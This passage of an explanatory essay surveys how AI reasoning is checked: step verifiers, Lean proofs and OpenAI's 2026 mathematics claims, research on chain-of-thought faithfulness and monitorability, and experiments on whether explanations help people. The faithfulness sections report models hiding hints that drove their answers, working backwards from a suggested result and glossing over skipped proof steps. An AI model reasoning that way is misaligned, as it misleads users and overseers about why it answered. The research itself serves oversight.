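Other developers train step verifiers for fields where logic alone isn't enough. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that search for documents while they reason, and its verifier checks both whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) checks instructions for biological experiments. It assesses each step and, separately, the whole procedure, which could catch instructions that use up a sample in one step and require it again later.

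*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies the method to notes that language models write about consultations. In one example, a note on a strained neck says that the patient will start ibuprofen. The verifier gives this step a probability of 0.0067 because the treatment is made up. It also gives the section a low score for leaving out an MRI scan, an omission that checking atomic claims would not reveal.

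Designers also have to decide what counts as a good step. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a verifier for several subjects, count even a correct step as bad if checking it would take detailed calculations or obscure references. This rule should favour reasoning that a reader can follow, but it could also penalise an expert's best argument, as Nguyen feared would happen when experts have to justify themselves to the public.

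### Proofs that a computer checks

Checking steps works best for formal proofs, because a program can examine every step. Philosophers were arguing about computers and proof long before language models could write proofs.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to work through them, which was more than anyone could check by hand.

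The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally, a mathematician could survey a proof from beginning to end. Anyone who accepted this one also had to believe that a computer had worked properly, and that belief rests on experience. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that "the computer says" had the same form and needed evidence that the computer was reliable.

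Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is a way of finding out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, Appel and Haken had changed only how mathematicians check proofs. That seems right, but Tymoczko's practical worry remains, because a reader who can't survey the proof still has to trust whatever checked it.

Georges Gonthier reduced that worry in 2005 by writing a version of the whole proof that Coq, a proof-checking program, could verify. Readers could then trust a general checker that people had tested on many other proofs, instead of having to trust a special-purpose program by Appel and Haken.

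Lean, which many mathematicians now use, works in a similar way. The author writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small part of the software, the kernel, checks every inference against fixed rules and rejects any that breaks them. As with Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1, it makes no difference who or what produced the proof.

A reader still has to trust the kernel and the computer, which could have faults, although other people can rerun the proof on different software. The proof also depends on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author can add a false axiom or type "sorry" to skip a step. However, Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, and any use of "sorry" will appear in that list.

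The reader must also make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means, and the kernel can't help with that. Suppose someone writes this in Lean:

```
For every patient: if the filtration rate is above 60 and below 30,
then ibuprofen is safe.
```

Lean would accept a proof that uses no medical facts, because no number is both above 60 and below 30. "Below 30" is probably a typo for "below 130". The proof is still valid, so a hospital that read only the words "ibuprofen is safe" and the certificate could hurt someone. Definitions can also mislead. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines one divided by zero as zero, which is harmless for people who know about the convention.

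### When the proof and the paper differ

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. OpenAI published both a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean version.

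*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code don't match. In at least one place, an estimate in Lemma 8.6, OpenAI's paper claims more than the Lean code proves. The Lean proof therefore can't guarantee that the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

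If Hansen is right, the Lean code gives mathematicians good grounds for believing the result, but they should be careful about the argument in the paper, because it may be a different proof that nobody has verified.

The next dispute was about the statement being proved. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while it was reviewed by five physicists, who later released the Lean code. A blog post called *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, that kind counts only if the solver also proves further properties.

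The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection that the announcement claimed too much could hold even if every line of the proof is correct. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle that objection, because the official problem is written in English.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each came with a proof a machine could recheck. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

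OpenAI was less careful on October 6, when it released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might have faults. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

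The first failure came within a day of the manuscripts' release, when OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Lean would have rejected any argument that needed the wrong sign.

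Reports differ on who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the proofs that nobody has formalised. Infobae also reports that another mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

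The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) reflect only the fatal mistakes that people found in the first day, in a collection whose list of summaries alone is about 40 pages long. Estimating the actual error rate would require experts to thoroughly check a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts, and nobody appears to have published such an estimate.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help establish the model's record, though it wouldn't show whether any particular proof is right.

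### Who vouches for the premises

A step verifier, a fact-checking program and Lean all take something as given. What they take as given differs a great deal from one field to another:

| What somebody checks | What a successful check establishes | Who or what vouches for the premises |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to a school mathematics problem | The answer follows from the question | Whoever set the question |
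| A proof in Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Mathematicians who accept the axioms and have read the definitions |
| A biography, by the method in *FActScore* | Wikipedia supports each claim | Wikipedia's editors and their sources |
| A note about a consultation | The note matches what happened | The doctor and the patient |
| The warning about ibuprofen | The advice follows from the record and the guidelines | The laboratory, the patient and the guideline committee |

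In school mathematics the premises can hardly be false, because the person who sets a question can stipulate them, for example that a train leaves at noon. The axioms of mathematics are open to philosophical doubt, but unlike medical premises, they don't go out of date or vary between patients. This is a large part of why checking steps works so well in mathematics, and a reason to be cautious about extending the results to medicine.

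In the ibuprofen case, a program that checks the claim "the patient takes an ACE inhibitor" against the record will find the drug listed and mark the claim as supported. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a patient whose record listed the drug had an 88% chance of actually taking it. A better step verifier would not catch the error in the other 12% of cases, and a model that translated the whole tree into Lean would produce a valid proof from a false premise. A pharmacist could remove most of the doubt by asking the patient to bring in his pills.

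## Whether a model's stated reasoning is what decided its answer

A pharmacist can find out whether the ibuprofen warning is right by checking every step and premise, but this won't show why the software issued it. If the software is a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, a doctor will probably assume that this reasoning decided the answer. Researchers test this in three ways. They add a hint to the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it, alter or delete written steps and see whether the answer changes, or compare the written reasoning with the activity inside the network.

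### Planting a hint

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, then gave them new questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position again, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Barez and colleagues report that the models' explanations never mentioned the position. The models wrote detailed arguments for whichever option they had picked, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment gave other reasons for choosing the stockings on the right.

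Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. It works like this:

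1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges that it depended on the hint.

Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, excluding a few cases in which the hint was only the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

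Young also judged the same cases a second way. A program searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three other models decided the cases in which it found none. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
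| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor probably arises because the two methods count different things. A model might write that a professor favours C, say it will work the problem out for itself, and then answer C. The word search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for an admission that the answer depended on the professor might not.

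DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. Each rate describes the model as tested with one set of hints and one judge, so neither is a general measure of DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness.

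Which text people read also matters. Reasoning models usually produce a long working text and then a short answer for the user. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the working text in about 87.5% of Young's cases but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A doctor whose software shows only the final answer could miss an influence that the model had written in its working text.

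### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. This could happen if a hint leads the model to look harder at the hinted option, find a real argument for it, and rely on that argument. The model's stated reasoning then leaves out the hint, which is part of the cause, but the argument it gives did help decide the answer. The test scores this the same as an argument the model made up to fit the hint. An undecided model may also switch answers after almost any change in wording, and if it happens to switch to the hinted option, the test records a hidden influence.

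Barez and colleagues accept the caution but think any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They add that a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model can mention the hint and still leave out other causes of its answer.

Hints that point to right answers may matter more than hints that point to wrong ones. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The bed on the kidney ward is more like a helpful hint, because it usually leads to the right warning. If the pattern holds outside logic puzzles, a model might well mention a suspicious note in the patient's file but not the bed.

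### Contradictions that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", whose correct answers can't both be no.

One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. It gave that answer 198 times out of 200. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those answers, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each argument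 looks reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison that the first relies on.

The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model did much better on one question than on its reverse, by at least 50 percentage points;
- across similar questions, it leaned towards yes or towards no;
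- the question it did worse on was the one where that leaning gave the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at about 13%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04%, or two pairs, when it was allowed a short chain of thought.

These rates are far lower than those from hint tests, but the method can detect only a bias that makes the model contradict itself and get an answer wrong. It would miss a bias towards answering no if no happened to be correct. Some of the contradictions may also come from different wording making the model recall different facts, rather than from bias. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that this explains all of them. In 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed but the facts did not. They also found signs of the bias inside the network before the reasoning began. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous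 despite heavy filtering, so the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from zero.

The same study found that some models skip steps in hard mathematics problems and hide the gap. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. To rule out every larger n, it tried one set of numbers that failed for n = 2, then claimed to have made a "careful examination of the constraints". When asked about that step in a separate conversation, the same model called it invalid. An ordinary check of the written steps would catch this flaw, but it would not show how the model reached the correct answer.

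### Changing the written steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning written before it. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, then asks what share of the population has at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of its original answer of 7.2%, so the written steps clearly influenced that answer.

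In another version of the test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of six, the other five probably didn't decide it. The results for an assistant with 175 billion weights varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting, averaged over all cuts |
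|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The logic questions are unusual because writing out the reasoning barely improved the model's score but often changed which option it chose. Reasoning can therefore influence a model's answers without making them more accurate.

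Two further tests checked whether the reasoning text helped the model through something other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come simply from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model wasn't relying on the exact phrasing. The first result may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which filler did help models trained to use it.

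Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. But *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises a possible confounder, which is that a larger model may already know more of the answers. In a different test, Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints.

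A model's stated reasoning can accurately describe why it gave an answer, even if it would have given the same answer without writing the reasoning out. If someone interrupted an experienced kidney specialist after her first sentence about the ibuprofen order, her advice would be the same, and the sentences she hadn't yet said could still be an accurate account of why she gave it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they started with a strong leaning towards it, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the leaning was weak.

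Networks can also reach one result by several routes at once. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall the answer, calculate it and match the problem to a similar one from training. If a tester deletes the line "12 × 12 = 144" and the answer stays the same, the line may still describe a route the model was using, because another route can take over. A tester can also wrongly conclude that a step mattered, because an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change only because the text is strange.

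### Looking inside the model

Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network looked up the result of adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

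This explanation is clearly unfaithful, but the model gave it afterwards, in reply to a question. Ericsson and Simon thought people were also worse at reporting their thoughts after a task than during it. A second case from the same research is closer to a chain of thought. The question involved a cosine, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which the cosine was 0.8, which led to 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. A reader could have checked the cosine with a calculator, but could not have learned from the text alone that the model had worked backwards.

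Tracing a single answer is laborious, so researchers are trying to automate the comparison. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translated the activity in each layer of a network into the words it made the model more likely to produce. They then trained a simple classifier on reasoning already labelled faithful or unfaithful. In the faithful examples, the activity stayed connected to words about the problem, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In the unfaithful ones, the connection to the problem faded early, and words about explaining and reporting became dominant.

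The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful reasoning, was about 0.74. Guessing would score 0.5, and language models that judged the reasoning of one of the two tested models from the text alone averaged about 0.58. This is progress, but a hospital couldn't rely on the classifier for individual cases. Suppose 10% of chains of thought are unfaithful and the classifier correctly classifies 74% of each kind. Of every 1,000 chains, it would flag 74 unfaithful ones and 234 faithful ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

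Detectors like this one may also be unstable. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested several types on nearly 15,000 chains of thought. More than 80% of the instability came from random variation between runs, although they had expected verdicts to change mainly with the type of problem or the model. Averaging several runs helped almost as much as their more elaborate detector. They also proved that a test which only observes how answers respond to changes can't distinguish a model that uses its reasoning from one that doesn't if both respond in the same way. This is nearly true by definition, but it is a good reason to keep looking inside the networks.

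### How many researchers assume faithfulness

To measure how often researchers take the chain of thought at face value, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods from the year or so up to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort them by their claims. In 217 papers, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a faithful account of how the model worked. Most of these papers relied on that assumption as part of a method, for instance by reading the chain of thought to find out why a model had made a mistake. In 31, an argument about safety or readiness for use depended on it. The share of papers relying on the assumption showed no sign of falling over the period.

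The share was higher in medicine, at 40% (14 of 35 papers). It was 14 of 37 for autonomous robots and vehicles, and 3 of 13 for law and finance. These are small numbers. If the 35 medical papers were a random sample of a larger literature, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. GPT-4o also processed only excerpts from each paper, although the researchers added manual checks for these three fields.

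A typical medical system that states its reasoning estimates the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and writes out steps that follow clinical guidelines. Its developers then describe it as more transparent. The steps may well help a radiologist check the diagnosis. But their agreement with the guidelines doesn't show what in the image led to the estimate, which the developers would need to know before using the system on scans from a different machine.

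### Useful for monitoring without being a full explanation

Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) defend the chain of thought by distinguishing two roles it can play. On an easy question, the model may already have its answer and the text only rationalises it, but on a hard one the text is part of the calculation. Just as most people need to write down intermediate figures to multiply two four-digit numbers, a model that can't solve a problem in one pass has to put intermediate results into the text, where a reader can see them. The algebra problems in Lanham and colleagues' experiment fit this account, because the model did much worse without its reasoning and changed its answer most often when the researchers cut that reasoning short.

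This is a good reason to rely more on a model's stated reasoning for difficult tasks than for easy ones, but that reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach the answer. For example, a model might need every line of its algebra to solve a problem, but choose between two methods because of a hint it never mentions.

Emmons and colleagues also argue that people who want to catch bad behaviour should judge written reasoning by its **monitorability** rather than its faithfulness. Reasoning is monitorable if a person or program reading it can detect a particular problem better than they could without it. Suppose 10% of the ibuprofen software's warnings depend on the patient's bed, and the written reasoning mentions the bed in 40% of those cases and in no others. Out of 1,000 warnings, 100 would depend on the bed and 40 of those would mention it, so the hospital would discover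 the fault within days. But a doctor who reads one warning that doesn't mention the bed learns very little, because the chance that the bed decided it falls only from 10% to about 6%.

The same text therefore gives the hospital good evidence but the doctor poor evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying that it is right.

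In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models look for security flaws in code. They found a direction in one model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw. When they removed it, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step of identifying a flaw influenced the verdict.

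They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Even with this information, the jury was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". In one case, all three models accepted an argument that a program could write past the end of its memory, although two human reviewers rejected the argument as technically wrong.

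In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the model read a hint from an authority. But a simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success didn't show that the reasoning had helped. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that researchers need separate evidence for faithfulness and for monitorability.

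Monitorability also varied sharply between model families in a study by Meek and colleagues, according to Young. A hospital that had measured how often its software's reasoning revealed a fault would have to measure this again after switching models.

### Training for more faithful explanations

In an early attempt to improve faithfulness, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues split each question into smaller ones (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023). In the strictest version, the model answers each small question separately and then combines the answers. A model asked only whether a filtration rate of 28 means poor kidney function can't base its reply on the patient's bed, because the question doesn't mention it. When the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning, the final answers changed more often than with an ordinary chain of thought,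 which shows that they depended more on the stated reasoning. But when the model combines the small answers, something else in the original question can still influence it.

Training a model to reason at length seems to make its stated reasoning somewhat more faithful. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, mentioned them only 7% of the time. But Chen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. Rewarding reasoning for looking harmless can make it less faithful, because the model may write more harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour.

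Newer methods reward explanations that are informative about the model's behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Peter Hase and Christopher Potts start from the idea that a good explanation of one answer should let a reader predict the model's answer to an altered question. If the software's stated reason for warning against ibuprofen is the patient's filtration rate, a reader would expect no warning for a similar patient with healthy kidneys. Arcuschin and colleagues report that this training raised monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points. They also cite a 2025 method by Turpin and colleagues that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6% by training models to mention the cues that influence them. It is less clear how well such gains carry over to influences that nobody thought to train on.

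Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place these methods in a general scheme. Developers usually score each of a model's responses separately. Pres and colleagues propose scoring related responses together and adding the result to the usual training goal:

```
usual training goal  +  λ × average consistency score
```

The consistency score could be 0 when the model's description of itself matches what it does and −1 when it doesn't, with λ setting how much the score counts. The formula must also keep the usual goal, because a model that warned every patient against ibuprofen, and described itself as doing so, would be perfectly consistent. A model can raise its score by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to match the description. The hospital would probably be very pleased if the ibuprofen software learned to use the filtration rate because its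 explanations kept citing it.

### Checking each claim against the model

People can also test an explanation before anyone relies on it, without retraining the model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model explains the decisions of another model, the player, in a survival game. The system drafts an explanation, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the game and running the player again. Suppose one claim is that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The system can remove the iron, and if the player still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

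To measure faithfulness, another model read each explanation and predicted what the player would do in altered situations. The researchers then ran the player in those situations to check the predictions. The predictions were right 46% of the time with claim-by-claim checking, 20% with the best alternative, and 18% when a language model reflected on its draft without running any tests. A plain language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on its explanations were right, which shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

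The benchmark has only 41 scenarios. The 46% depends partly on which predictions the evaluating model chose to make, and a cautious explanation may lead to easier predictions, so the figure isn't the share of true statements in an explanation.

A hospital could test its ibuprofen software in much the same way. If the software lists the patient's kidneys as the reason for a warning, a tester can change the filtration rate from 28 to 90 and run it again. If the warning remains, the tester can restore the rate and change the patient's ward. But changing one fact at a time can mislead when either of two causes would be enough. If the software warns whenever the kidneys are poor or the bed is on the kidney ward, the warning will disappear only when both facts are changed together, and a tester who changes them separately will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

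## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A doctor at the bedside may have only a minute or two to decide whether to act on a warning from AI software. She has the explanation that came with it, but she can't test that explanation as a developer could, by altering the data and running the software again. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help people in her position accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In most of them, explanations made little difference, and in some they made people worse at noticing mistakes.

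### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose hospitals A and B both add explanations to their software. In each hospital, 70 of every 100 warnings are right. Before the change, doctors accepted 50 of the right warnings and 20 of the wrong ones, so they made 60 good decisions out of 100. The explanations then raise their trust, and doctors in both hospitals accept 80 warnings instead of 70:

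| | Software is right (70 warnings) | Software is wrong (30 warnings) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor accepts** | Appropriate: 68 in A, 52 in B | Overreliance: 12 in A, 28 in B |
| **Doctor rejects** | Underreliance: 2 in A, 18 in B | Appropriate: 18 in A, 2 in B |

Hospital A's doctors now make 86 good decisions, and hospital B's make 54. A survey about trust, or a count of accepted warnings, could give the same result at both hospitals. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, reports that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by watching what people do.

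Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance on AI by its outcome. Suppose two people with identical finances apply for loans and an AI system predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Judged by outcome, a banker who accepted both predictions relied appropriately on the AI in one case and too much in the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the banker relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or the banker's own judgment. That is fairer for a single decision, but when researchers compare explanations over thousands of decisions, luck matters much less and counting outcomes works reasonably well.

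People can also accept an AI system's answers exactly when they are right and still decide badly. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. With its help, Avery, who gets 80% of the answers right alone, would reach 82%, and Blake, who gets 50% right alone, would reach 55%. Many researchers therefore look for **complementary performance**, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

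### Explanations that persuade either way

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow its advice will raise their scores. This may be why many early experiments seemed to show that explanations work. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own, barely better than chance, and 74.6% of the time with an AI system's advice and explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight such studies and found that in every one the AI would have done better by itself than people did with its help.

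They then ran a fairer test, using AI systems about as accurate as the people they advised. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

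On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them. The other two tasks also showed no significant benefit from explanations. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and mislead them when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

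The law questions suggest why. No program of the time could write good enough arguments, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. A competent argument for option C gives readers some reason to choose it, even if the correct answer is B.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make some obvious errors and began to discount its advice.

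The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis that combined results from 27 articles, also found little benefit from explanations. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show which inputs mattered, those that show similar cases, and those that describe what would change the result.

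Written explanations of AI advice had a small positive effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing people's willingness to overrule wrong advice. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from no effect to a 33% increase in the odds of a correct decision.

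### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Some explanations can work well even when the average effect is close to zero. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. They ran five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

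The drawn path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept wrong exits less often.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the costs of each strategy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong answer is as bad as wasting 20 minutes. Since the AI is wrong one time in five, accepting its answer unchecked costs an average of four minutes. Following the drawn path takes one minute, and anyone who finds a mistake must then solve the maze:

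| | Accept unchecked | Solve the maze | Check the path, and solve only if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 1.2 minutes |
| Large maze | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

Someone facing the small maze should solve it, with or without the path. On the large maze, accepting the answer takes the least time on average without the path, but checking takes less once the path is there. If a mistake wasted 50 minutes instead of 20, accepting unchecked would waste ten minutes on average, so even a person without the path should solve the large maze. People in the experiments responded to incentives in roughly this way. They accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more, and explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. For example, a path written out as "left, up, right, up" is harder to check than one drawn on the maze.

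Every wrong answer in the experiment came with a visible mistake, an advantage that explanations often lack elsewhere. A language model that gives a wrong diagnosis, for example, may support it with an argument that has no obvious flaw.

Fok and Weld proposed a general rule that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanations allowed this. In five of them the explanations did, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but it isn't an independent test of the rule, because Fok and Weld sorted results that were already published, and whether an explanation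 allows verification is partly a matter of opinion.

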